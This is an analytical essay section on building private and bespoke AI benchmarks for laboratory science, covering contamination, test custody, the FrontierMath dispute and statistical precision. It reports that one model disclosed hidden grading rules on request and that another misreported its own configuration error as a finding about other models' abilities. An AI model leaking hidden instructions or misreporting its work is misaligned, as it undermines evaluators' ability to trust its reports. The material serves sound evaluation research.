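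The failed DNA assembly would become a different task under each method. To use recent material, a builder would need a new paper that reports plates full of colonies without the insert. Scientists rarely publish mistakes as routine as forgetting to add DpnI, so the paper would probably describe a more unusual cause, such as a fault in a new cloning kit. That would make the task less typical of everyday cloning.

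A test builder using simulated data could ask what share of the colonies came from leftover template. Suppose the program produces 200 colonies on the main plate and 90 on the control plate, which received half as many cells. An agent that overlooks the difference in cell numbers would answer $90/200$, or 45%. The correct estimate is $(2 \times 90)/200$, or 90%. Unequal plating is a plausible fault, but a real notebook might not record how many cells went on each plate.

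To alter a fact, the builder could invent a world where DpnI destroys the unmarked PCR copies and spares the marked template. Treatment would then leave only empty colonies. A good biologist would suspect that someone had mixed up the tubes, especially since a real enzyme, DpnII, does cut unmarked DNA. For the task to be fair, it would have to let the agent test a fresh tube of DpnI on marked and unmarked DNA.

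A virtual instrument would let the agent choose the amount of template and the length of the DpnI treatment, then return a colony count. The laboratory would first have to measure colony counts across a grid of conditions. Testing five template amounts at four treatment times, with three repeats of each combination, would take 60 plates, far more than anyone would normally prepare to solve this problem.

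A builder working from unpublished records could use the biologist's own notebook, including the smeared lane and the old batch of cells. If the biologist had repeated the assembly with and without DpnI, the builder could withhold those counts until the agent asked for the right experiment. The agent would then have to find the cause from the evidence she had at the time, and the answer key would come from a real result.

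## Private tests: what secrecy protects and what it prevents others from checking

A builder who has the biologist's unpublished notebook may decide never to release the task made from it. That keeps the DpnI answer out of training data, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the question is fair or the answer key is right.

### The argument for secrecy

The case for withholding test items rests on four claims:

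1. Published items end up in training data.
2. A model that has trained on an item scores higher on it than its ability warrants.
3. Withholding items keeps them away from models.
4. Withheld items measure the same ability as public ones.

Published test items reach the training data of at least some developers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which have had only the first, general stage of training. Each model received a few solved examples and a test question, and could keep writing after its answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same tests, word for word and with their answers. It reproduced 34.6% of GPQA-Main, a set of difficult science questions, and 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

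However, publication doesn't always lead to this. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced none of GPQA-Main and 9.1% of HumanEval, perhaps because its developer filtered the training data more carefully. But a test builder can't know in advance which developers will filter carefully, and a count of exact copies misses inexact memorization.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 has grading rules that agents can't see while they work. One task requires a four-part harmony but doesn't specify the singers' vocal ranges. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, its answer included all four ranges from the hidden rules. When it was solving tasks normally, its output included apparent hidden rules on 14.3% of them, compared with 1.6% for its predecessor.

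How much exposure raises scores is harder to estimate. Marking every reproduced item wrong lowered ERNIE's average from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last of the four models. This drop overstates the effect, because ERNIE could surely have solved some of those items without having seen them.

New questions give a better estimate. Researchers wrote GSM1k, a set of school mathematics problems, to match the public set GSM8K. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by up to 13% on the new problems. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) gives a maximum of 8% for the same comparison, perhaps from a different version of the study. Either drop could change the ranking of closely matched models.

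The claim that withholding items keeps them away from models is the weakest of the four. Developers guard the weights of their best models, as *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out, so an evaluator usually has to send each question to the developer's servers. ARC Prize, which sets puzzles for AI models, calls one of its collections "semi-private" for this reason. It requires developers not to retain the data but accepts that some may leak over time. ARC Prize keeps another 120 tasks fully private for the final scoring of its competition, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

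If a model's weights are public, the evaluator can run it on servers other than the developer's. The research group Epoch AI did this when it tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on FrontierMath, its mostly private set of hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives data security as the reason.

Testers normally send the developer the questions without the answer key, but this gives little protection when an expert can solve them quickly. A molecular biologist on the developer's staff could write the key for the failed assembly question in a minute. The developer may also receive the rubric. Benchling's protocol benchmark used GPT-5.6 Terra as the judge, so OpenAI's servers presumably received the marking criteria along with the responses being graded.

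The answers to private questions about old papers are still public, and even an original problem may have a published shortcut. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a private FrontierMath problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

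A developer can get an inflated score on a private test without seeing any of it. Cruz and Aji cite evidence that developers tried up to 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and released only the best. Suppose a private test has 50 tasks and 27 equally good versions each pass about 30% of them. Each score would have a standard error of about 6.5 points, so the highest would on average be about 13 points too high if chance affected each version independently. Versions of one model tend to fail the same tasks, so the real effect would be smaller. A test's owner can limit this inflation by restricting the number of runs and publishing every result.

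Secrecy therefore reduces exposure but does not prevent it. This is still useful, because a developer that receives questions during a test has to break an agreement to train on them, whereas anyone can train on a public file by accident.

Withheld items also may not measure the same ability as public ones. A builder might publish the tidiest cases and keep the messy ones, and a model would then score lower on the private set without having memorised anything. In *GeneBench-Pro*, most models, including the strongest GPT models, passed less often on 50 withheld problems than on the full test. OpenAI had not chosen the 50 at random. Assigning items to the public and private sets at random largely solves this problem. A builder can also compare the difficulty of the two sets using a model that predates the test.

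### What LAB-Bench's withheld fifth could detect

FutureHouse withheld a fifth of LAB-Bench so that it could compare models' scores on public and private questions. With about 2,000 public questions, 500 private ones and a pass rate near 50%, the standard error of the gap between the two scores is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{500}+\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{2000}} = 0.025$$

or 2.5 percentage points. A gap has to reach about twice that before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so leakage worth less than about 5 points would usually go unseen. A model that would otherwise pass half the questions could memorise 200 of the public answers before its score rose that much. Even then, the comparison would catch it only about half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the leak would have to be worth about 7 points.

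Withholding more questions would make the comparison only slightly more precise. An even split of the same 2,500 questions gives a standard error of 2.0 points. The standard error is much larger for single categories. If FutureHouse withheld a fifth of the 41 Cloning Scenarios, it would be comparing 8 questions with 33, and the standard error would be about 20 points.

The gap between public and private scores also misses leaks that raise both. Many LAB-Bench questions come from published papers, and a model that remembers the papers has the same advantage on the private fifth of the questions. Training on test questions can have a similar effect. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of French and English models, one version of which was deliberately trained on the test sets of many benchmarks. That version's scores also rose on some benchmarks left out of the training, by as much as 17 points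 on CareQA, a medical test. Some of that gain may be real learning and some may be practice with the question format, but in either case a public-private gap would understate how much the exposure raised scores.

### Who holds the test

How much a reader can trust a private score depends largely on who holds the test. There are four main kinds of custodian.

| Custodian | Example | Advantage | Main weakness |
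|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | OpenAI | Can test a model early without sending tasks to anyone else | Can tune its models to the test |
| Outside evaluator | Epoch AI | Can run rival models in the same way | Depends on developers for access and sometimes money |
| Government institute | UK AI Security Institute | Has no model to sell and can handle hazardous material | May test rarely or leave models unnamed |
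| Vendor of test data | Scale AI | Has experts who can write new tasks | May sell data to the developers it ranks |

An AI developer can gain an advantage on its own test without training on it. It can compare several versions of a model on the test and release the one that scores best, or adjust the harness until the score improves. Other developers can't do this if they have never seen the tasks.

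Outside evaluators avoid this conflict but can have others. xAI paid Epoch AI to test Grok 4 and supplied computing credits. Epoch AI disclosed this, signed no confidentiality agreement and kept the right to publish whatever it found.

Government institutes have less of a commercial interest. However, in a review for Epoch AI, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) found that outside bodies, including the UK institute, tested models less often than developers did and did not always name the models they tested. Vendors such as Scale AI, which runs private leaderboards, and Gamow Labs, which made LabBench, also have an interest in showing that models still fail the kind of task the vendors sell.

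A builder can also divide one test between custodians. OpenAI released GeneBench-Pro, its simulated genomics problems, in three parts:

- It published 10 problems, with their data and a detailed report on how each one works.
- It gave 50 others to Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently.
- It kept the remaining 69 for itself.

The published problems let a geneticist judge whether the faults in the data look realistic. Artificial Analysis can test any developer's model, so readers don't have to rely on OpenAI to test its competitors. But OpenAI wrote all 129 problems and has every answer. If it had tuned its models to the test, their scores on the 50 would be too high as well. GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over Claude Opus 4.8 may well be genuine, but outside geneticists could check it more rigorously by writing new problems by the same method and keeping them from OpenAI until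 the models had been tested.

### The dispute over FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. The public learned only then that OpenAI had funded the test. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) reports that an Epoch AI contractor then complained online that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the connection.

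Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* stated in January 2025 that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had the questions and solutions except for a held-out set of 50. Epoch AI was still finalising that set, and OpenAI would receive its questions but not its solutions. Epoch AI also said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material.

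The critic Gary Marcus called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" and asked whether OpenAI had used the problems indirectly, for example to produce similar training data. None of this establishes that OpenAI trained on FrontierMath, but outsiders had no way to find out, and a verbal agreement about training doesn't obviously cover using the problems to choose between models or to generate similar problems.

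Epoch AI has since become much more open about who has what. When it tested GPT-5.4 Pro, it reported that OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 unpublished problems in the three easier tiers, and to 28 of the 48 in the hardest. It also gave separate scores:

| Problems | OpenAI had the solutions | Epoch AI held the solutions back |
|---|---|---|
| Three easier tiers | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
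| Hardest tier | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. In the easier tiers, the standard error of the gap is about 7.5 points, so the result is compatible with no benefit from access or with a benefit of 20 points. In the hardest tier, the score was higher on the held-out problems, the opposite of what leakage would produce. An exact test gives about a 7% chance of a difference that large between equally hard sets, so it may be luck, or the held-out problems may be easier. These results give no sign that access helped, but sets of 53 and 20 problems are too small to show whether it did.

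Errors in the FrontierMath problems turned out to be a bigger issue. In June 2026, after an AI-assisted review, Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by a consultancy, reports that scores rose while the ranking of the models stayed broadly the same.

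Outsiders could have found few of these errors, because only 12 problems were public. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of FrontierMath. Phylo, by contrast, could repair BixBench without asking its builders for secret files. But publishing a test doesn't guarantee that anyone checks it carefully. GSM8K was public for years before researchers released a cleaned version. Cruz and Aji report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of errors on the original, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on the cleaned version.

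### What developers report about their private tests

A builder can keep the tasks secret and still explain how the test works. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its 28 criteria include the number of tasks, how the builder marked them, how well humans did on them and which version of the model was tested. A report should also include one example task with an answer.

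Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were at least partly met by at least one. No report met the remaining seven, one of which was to include an example task. Anthropic's report described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, but readers couldn't tell whether it tested recall of facts or the ability to plan.

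Details of the method can matter as much as the tasks. OpenAI reported the same score, 59%, for o3 and the older o1 on a test of troubleshooting in virology, using a format with one correct option per question. When SecureBio, which built the test, required models to find every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report could easily have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this work.

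All three reports came out before the standard, so their developers could not have followed it. Reporting on tests of ordinary laboratory skills improved in at least one case the following year, when OpenAI published ten complete GeneBench-Pro problems. This is weak evidence about reporting on tests of dangerous knowledge, where developers have more reason to be cautious.

Ho and Berg reached similar conclusions in June 2025 from the biology tests of eight developers. They found no information on whether four of them (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had run such tests. For the other four, the tests with clear public descriptions were mostly saturated, and the rest were described in so little detail that readers had to take the results on trust. In one Anthropic trial, people with only the internet scored 25%, and the threshold for serious concern was five times that, which would be 125%.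 The report didn't state the maximum score.

Some developers also withhold biology tests because publishing them could help someone build a weapon. Ho and Berg accept this reason but doubt that it explains everything developers withhold. It is hard to see, for example, how publishing the maximum score on a scale could be dangerous.

Two of the gaps they identified have since narrowed. They wanted wet-lab studies, and Hong and colleagues' trial with novices is one. They also complained that models were rarely tested on other developers' benchmarks. Google DeepMind has now published scores for its own, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on Anthropic's BioMysteryBench. But BioMysteryBench tests data analysis, so comparisons on private weapons-related tests may be as scarce as before.

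### Ways to check a private test

| Remedy | What outsiders learn | What they still can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Outside custodian | How rival models compare under the same conditions | The quality of the tasks |
| Public samples | What a task looks like and how the builder marks it | Whether the other tasks are as good |
| Reporting standard | How the builder made, ran and marked the test | The tasks and answer keys |
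| Scheduled retirement | Every task, after a delay | The tasks now in use |

Public samples and a reporting standard take little effort to provide, so there is rarely a good reason to omit them. *M-GATE* (2026), a language test, combines them by publishing its method, results and some examples while withholding only the live questions. But the builder usually chooses the samples, and will naturally choose good ones. OpenAI, for example, picked its ten public GeneBench-Pro problems from those that had passed outside review.

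When details are too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues propose that the developer give them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include that body's statement in its report. The statement is only as reliable as the body's expertise and access allow, but it is much better than the developer's assurance alone.

Scheduled retirement, in which a builder regularly publishes some of its private tasks, does the most to expose faulty ones. Suppose a builder has 100 private tasks and publishes a random 20 each year. If outside scientists find errors in 8 of the first 20, they can estimate that about 40% of the original set is faulty, with a 95% interval from roughly 19% to 64%. That estimate is imprecise, but it would have been enough to alert people to the faulty tasks in FrontierMath. The builder has to choose the tasks at random, because the oldest or easiest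 ones reveal less about the rest.

Cruz and Aji propose a stricter version, modelled on the mathematics olympiads. Developers submit their models before the organisers reveal any tasks, and one harness runs them all. Beforehand, the organisers publish a hash of the sealed task file, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. They release everything afterwards. Task writers normally can't enter models. These rules would prevent a test's owner from tuning a model to it and would limit each developer to one attempt.

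The drawback is that every exam needs new tasks, which are hard to produce in laboratory science. ARC Prize releases a new version of its puzzles roughly once a year, but Li and colleagues got only 25 tasks from three months of biomedical papers. In mathematics, Epoch AI also avoids leaked answers by using unsolved problems whose solutions a computer can check (*About FrontierMath*). The nearest laboratory equivalent is an experiment that nobody has run, and someone would have to run it before anyone could mark the answers.

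For most laboratory tests, the best compromise is probably to have an outside custodian, publish a few samples, and retire and release randomly chosen problems at a pace the builder can sustain. If the records belong to a company that will never release them, retirement may be impossible, but the builder can still bring in reviewers under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI gave each GeneBench-Pro reviewer access to a private folder containing only the problems that person was reviewing, to limit exposure.

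## Tests built from one laboratory's work

A bespoke test takes its tasks from the work of one laboratory or organisation. The biologist with the failed assembly and her colleagues could make one from their own notebooks and use it to decide whether an agent would help them. Such tests are often private, meaning that outsiders cannot see the tasks, because few laboratories publish their notebooks. A test made from one laboratory's published notebooks would still be bespoke.

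| Source of the tasks | Outsiders can see them | Outsiders can't see them |
|---|---|---|
| One laboratory or organisation | Tasks from a group's open notebook | Tasks from a company's confidential records |
| Many sources | The 80% of LAB-Bench that FutureHouse published | The 20% that it withheld |

The shellfish records that Wan and Zhu used in TwinLab-Bench would be enough to build a small custom test that anyone could inspect. Publishing the tasks would help outsiders find errors in the answer key, but it would not make one laboratory's problems more typical of another's.

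### Routine data from an enzyme company's field

BioBasicsBench, OpenAI's set of 100 everyday tasks, draws on real experiments with the enzyme-design company Ligo. DeepTech reports that an agent has to read gels, plates and instrument output, find mistakes, and judge whether the evidence is strong enough to support a conclusion.

GPT-6 Astra averaged 66.7% at a setting that lets the model reason for longer about each task. OpenAI warned that a higher score doesn't mean a model can make reliable judgments in a laboratory. It said that reading images, checking controls and using the context of an experiment still need work.

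An enzyme-design company is a good source of routine data, because its scientists typically make many variants of a gene, put them into bacteria and check the colonies. But if most of the experiments came from Ligo's own benches, the test is more specific to one company's work than its title suggests. For a group that works with mice or human tissue, "everyday wet-lab science" involves far fewer colony plates. A few other laboratories could check how well the test represents their work by collecting a month of their raw images and counting how many resemble a task in the test.

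### Sixteen tasks from unpublished experiments

Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Science Prediction Universe*, tested whether agents can predict the results of experiments. Their benchmark has 100 public tasks from recent papers and 16 private ones from unpublished experiments that they carried out with partner laboratories. The agent receives the procedure and a list of candidates, such as variants of a protein, and ranks them by the outcome it expects. It has up to eight hours and can search the web and run simulations. The private tasks come from four series of experiments:

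| Series | Tasks | What the agent ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Nanobodies (small antibody fragments) against the coronavirus spike protein | 8 | Variants by binding or by yield |
| Chemical reactions | 3 | Reaction conditions by yield |
| Battery electrolytes | 2 | Solvents by conductivity or by the voltage range they tolerate |
| Magrolimab, an antibody | 3 | Variants by yield and purity, or by two measures of binding |

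A program scores each ranking by its correlation with the measured order. If $d_i$ is the difference between the submitted and measured rank of candidate $i$, and there are $n$ candidates without ties, the score is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A perfect ranking scores 1 and random rankings average 0. An agent that ranked five candidates correctly, except for swapping first with second and fourth with fifth, would score $1 - 24/120 = 0.8$.

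Tu and colleagues ran 13 configurations, each a model with a particular harness and reasoning setting, once on every task. Eleven completed enough private tasks for a meaningful average, and their averages ranged from 0.206 for GLM-5.3 Flash to 0.405 for Claude Opus 5. The 95% intervals were between 0.28 and 0.49 wide, and the interval for Opus 5 ran from 0.191 to 0.588. Most configurations clearly beat random guessing, but no two differed detectably. Qwen3.8 Max came last on the public tasks and second among the eleven on the private ones, the kind of reversal that chance produces in a test this small.

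The intervals are probably still too narrow for generalising to other laboratories. Tu and colleagues calculated them by resampling tasks, which treats the 16 tasks as independent, but half come from one nanobody project. Each set of nanobodies also appears in two tasks, once for binding and once for yield. If agents do better on some projects than on others, the four unequal series provide about as much information as three series of equal size.

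Results also varied greatly within a series. All 13 configurations scored between 0.89 and 0.95 at ranking electrolytes by conductivity, but the 12 that received a score for ranking electrolytes by voltage range got between −0.55 and 0.07. A battery laboratory that tested agents only on conductivity would overestimate how well they predict its results.

### Epoch AI's test of its own office work

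Epoch AI has built a test from its staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports results for six models on five kinds of task, including graphic design and planning research projects. Models are scored on the share of criteria for an employee's work that their output meets. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 65%, but Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if a person had submitted it.

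In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A biologist would make a similar error by mistaking a dead batch of cells for evidence that a gene is toxic.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the next round, which included newer models. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

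The gap may well mean that Epoch AI's work requires something its index doesn't capture, but a test with few tasks can produce a gap like this by chance. If the November round also had five kinds of task, and the gap between the two models had a standard deviation of 20 points across them, the standard error of the average gap would be about 9 points. A gap of 17 points would then be suggestive but not conclusive.

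All of this is office research, so the scores are weak evidence of how either model would do at the bench. They matter to laboratories because two models with nearly equal general scores may differ a lot on one organisation's work, and the organisation can't find that out from a general index.

### Whether the test predicts usefulness at home

Epoch AI also has one encouraging case in which a bespoke test predicted that a model would be useful in the organization's own work. Hong, Burnham and Bye removed a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. This is the kind of evidence a laboratory should look for, although it covers a single, simple task and the people who judged the charts also decided whether to use them.

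A test built from a laboratory's own work can also show that a model won't do that work at all. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average on the public tasks in *Science Prediction Universe*, but that average leaves out the 56% of tasks that its developer's biological-safety filter blocked. The filter also blocked every private nanobody and Magrolimab task. A nanobody group that chose its agent from the public ranking would have picked one that was blocked from answering its routine questions, so blocked tasks should count as failures for such a group.

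DeepTech describes AI Scientists' Last Exam (AISLE), in which seven models controlled equipment in two automated laboratories through 4,079 real experiments. In many of these, a model had to find a mixture of liquids that matched a target colour. The team also simulated the laboratories. GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 at optimising mixtures in simulation and 16.46 on the physical equipment. Even if the two sets of tasks did not match exactly, a gap that large suggests that a test modelled on a laboratory can badly overestimate how well an agent will perform there.

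Usefulness also depends on the people who receive the advice. Suppose that correct advice about a failed experiment saves $s$ days, following wrong advice wastes $w$ days, and reading the answer takes $c$ days. If the agent is right with probability $p$, the average saving is

$$ps - (1-p)w - c$$

With $s = 5$, $w = 3$ and $c = 0.25$, an agent that is right 40% of the time saves nothing, and one that is right 60% of the time saves about a day and a half per problem. But if the biologist can recognise all the wrong advice as she reads it, even the weaker agent saves her 1.75 days. An agent with a given score can therefore be useful to an experienced group and useless to a group of new students. Active Site's trial with novices shows how far experts can misjudge the benefit to beginners when they rely on written tests.

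The most direct way to measure usefulness would be to toss a coin each time an experiment fails, consult the agent only on heads, and record how long each problem takes to solve. Few laboratories have enough failures for this. If solution times have a standard deviation of five days and the agent saves two days on average, the laboratory would need about 100 problems in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. A custom test is therefore a reasonable substitute, provided that the laboratory treats a high score as a reason to try the agent on real problems, not as proof that it will help.

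### Whether it predicts usefulness elsewhere

For a prediction about other laboratories, the number of laboratories in the test matters, as it did with simulated ones, but so does the number of tasks from each. Let $\sigma_{\text{lab}}$ be the standard deviation of an agent's true average score between laboratories, and $\sigma_{\text{task}}$ that of its scores on tasks within one laboratory. If a builder samples $L$ laboratories at random and takes $n$ tasks from each, the variance of the overall score, as an estimate of the average across all laboratories, is

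$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{lab}}^2}{L} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{task}}^2}{Ln}$$

The standard error is the square root of this. With spreads of 10 points between laboratories and 40 points between tasks, it comes to:

| Laboratories | Tasks from each | Total tasks | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 10.8 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10.1 |
| 7 | 3 | 21 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 5.1 |
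| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.1 |

Adding tasks from the same laboratory soon stops helping. Going from 100 tasks to 1,000 reduces the error by less than a point, while spreading the original 100 over ten laboratories halves it. Even 21 tasks from seven laboratories give a slightly smaller error than 100 from one. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a similarly structured OpenAI test, Bio-Probe, which uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. The model estimates the probability that each experiment supports a given hypothesis.

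For the laboratory that supplied the tasks, only the variation between tasks contributes to the standard error. If the 100 tasks are a random sample of its work, the standard error is $40/\sqrt{100}$, or 4 points. A test that is fairly precise for that laboratory can therefore be very imprecise for others.

The spread of 40 points suits tasks that an agent mostly passes or fails outright. Scores based on many criteria vary less between tasks. In Reilly and colleagues' LabBench, the spread for GPT-6 Astra is roughly 16 points, judging by the error bars. Less of the error then comes from the tasks, so the number of laboratories matters even more.

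There is very little evidence about the true spread between laboratories, but AISLE set matching tasks at two sites. On four-component mixtures, 3 of 54 runs met the standard in Sydney, and 15 did in Singapore. If Singapore also had 54 runs, the success rates were 6% and 28%, which implies a spread of about 15 points after allowing for chance. Two sites are far too few for a reliable estimate, and the equipment may explain some of the gap, but an assumed spread of 10 points doesn't look pessimistic. Laboratories in different fields would probably differ more than two automated sites that mix coloured liquids.

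Comparisons between agents should transfer to other laboratories better than the scores themselves. If one laboratory's gels are unusually hard to read, all agents will score lower on them, and subtracting one agent's score from another's removes much of that effect. The improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on BioBasicsBench is therefore more likely to hold in another laboratory than Astra's score of 66.7%.

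Agents can still rank differently for laboratories with different needs. The AISLE team secretly introduced pipetting errors into some experiments, and models returned to the target in 12 of the 20 affected runs. Gemini, which had scored highest at optimising mixtures on the real equipment, did not recover in any of its three runs. With so few runs this could be bad luck, but a laboratory with ageing pipettes might reasonably prefer an agent that notices faults to one that optimises well when everything works.

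### Local habits in the answer key

Someone who builds a test from one laboratory's work can also mistake that laboratory's habits for the only correct answers. Suppose the biologist's group never uses DpnI because its head learned to cut the PCR product out of a gel instead. If the recorded fix for the empty colonies was "purify from a gel", a marker who followed the key strictly would fail an agent that recommended DpnI, even though that advice would be just as sound and probably quicker to follow.

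A laboratory's habits often have good local reasons, as did many of the changes in Benchling's protocol benchmark. If a group has no DpnI and delivery takes two weeks, gel purification is the better answer for that group. An answer key that reflects such habits can therefore be right for testing whether an agent is useful in that laboratory but wrong for a general benchmark.

The fairest solution is to tell the agent about the constraint, for example that the freezer contains no DpnI, so that an outsider could work out the choice. If the group can't state a reason for its choice, the key should accept both methods. A laboratory could also run its test with and without its handbook of standard procedures. If the score rises from 50% to 70% with the handbook, much of what looked like poor scientific judgment was ignorance of local practice, which the laboratory can fix by giving the agent the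 handbook.

Tu and colleagues reduce the problem by asking about measurements such as a nanobody's yield, which doesn't depend on which variant the scientists preferred. Another group using different host cells might still get a different order of yields, so the instructions specify the host cells and procedure.

### Confidentiality and expert time

The records that would make the best test are often the ones a laboratory least wants to share, because they may contain unpublished results, details of a partner's compounds or inventions it hasn't yet patented. Unless the laboratory runs the model on its own computers, it has to send these records to the company that hosts the model.

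Hiding sensitive details makes the task less realistic. If a biologist replaces the name of her gene with "gene A", the agent can't work out that the protein may be toxic to bacteria, which is a common reason for getting few colonies. Using projects that the laboratory has already published avoids the confidentiality problem but brings back contamination. Abandoned projects are often a good compromise, since nobody plans to patent or publish them and they contain plenty of failures. However, they may over-represent the hardest problems, because the laboratory gave up on them.

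Expert time probably costs more than running the agents. For a test of 25 tasks, a scientist who knows the project might need three hours per task to collect the records and write the key, and two colleagues might each spend an hour attempting each task. That comes to 125 hours, or $12,500 to $25,000 at the $100 to $200 an hour that *GeneBench-Pro* assumes. Testing two agents three times on each task would produce 150 answers, and marking them at ten minutes each would take another 25 hours.

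By comparison, Tu and colleagues estimate that their public runs cost an average of $0.22 to $66 each, depending on the configuration. At those prices, the 150 runs would cost $33 to about $9,900. The laboratory may not need the most expensive setting, because GPT-6 Astra took almost five times as long at maximum effort as at medium effort without scoring higher.

A model used to mark answers might approve some that the laboratory's scientists would reject, since Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. To save time, a laboratory could still let a model mark the easy criteria, such as whether the answer mentions the control plate, and have a scientist mark the final recommendation.

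### How a laboratory could build a small test

A group of ten scientists could build a useful test in a few weeks:

1. List every problem and decision from the past year's notebooks, then draw about 25 at random. Choosing the most memorable ones would make the test harder and less representative.
2. For each, collect the files that existed at the time, including the irrelevant ones, and remove anything written afterwards. Check file names and dates for clues.
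3. Base the answer key on what the group later found out, if it did. Where the group only made a choice, ask two colleagues who don't know the outcome what they would do, and accept any answer that they can defend.
4. Write down any local constraints that a new employee would learn in the first week, and give them to the agent.
5. Run each agent three times per task with the software and settings that the group would really use.
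6. Mark the answers without knowing which agent wrote them, and record separately whether each would have saved time, wasted it or made no difference.

The group should also read the failed runs before trusting the scores. In *Science Prediction Universe*, the grader initially rejected 94 public rankings because of small formatting errors, such as a wrong label in the file. When Tu and colleagues recovered such rankings from the public and private tasks, Claude Opus 5 moved from ninth place to second. A scientist reading a chatbot's reply wouldn't care about the label, so the higher score is the right one for this purpose.

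With 25 tasks and a standard deviation of 40 points across them, the standard error of an agent's average score on the laboratory's own work is 8 points. If the gap between two agents varies as much from task to task, a difference of less than about 16 points in their averages could easily be chance. Repeating the runs would reduce the error from an agent's inconsistency, but not the error from having only 25 tasks. The group can therefore use the test to learn whether an agent solves most of the group's problems or hardly any, but usually not which of two leading agents is better.

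The group can improve the test with little extra work by continuing it with new problems. Whenever an experiment fails, someone gives the agent the current notes and saves its answer, which nobody reads until the group has found the cause. Nobody knows the solution when the agent answers, so the agent can't have seen it, and hindsight can't influence which files the scientist chooses. At two problems a week, the group would have about 100 answers after a year, enough to bring the standard error down to 4 points if it used the same agent throughout.
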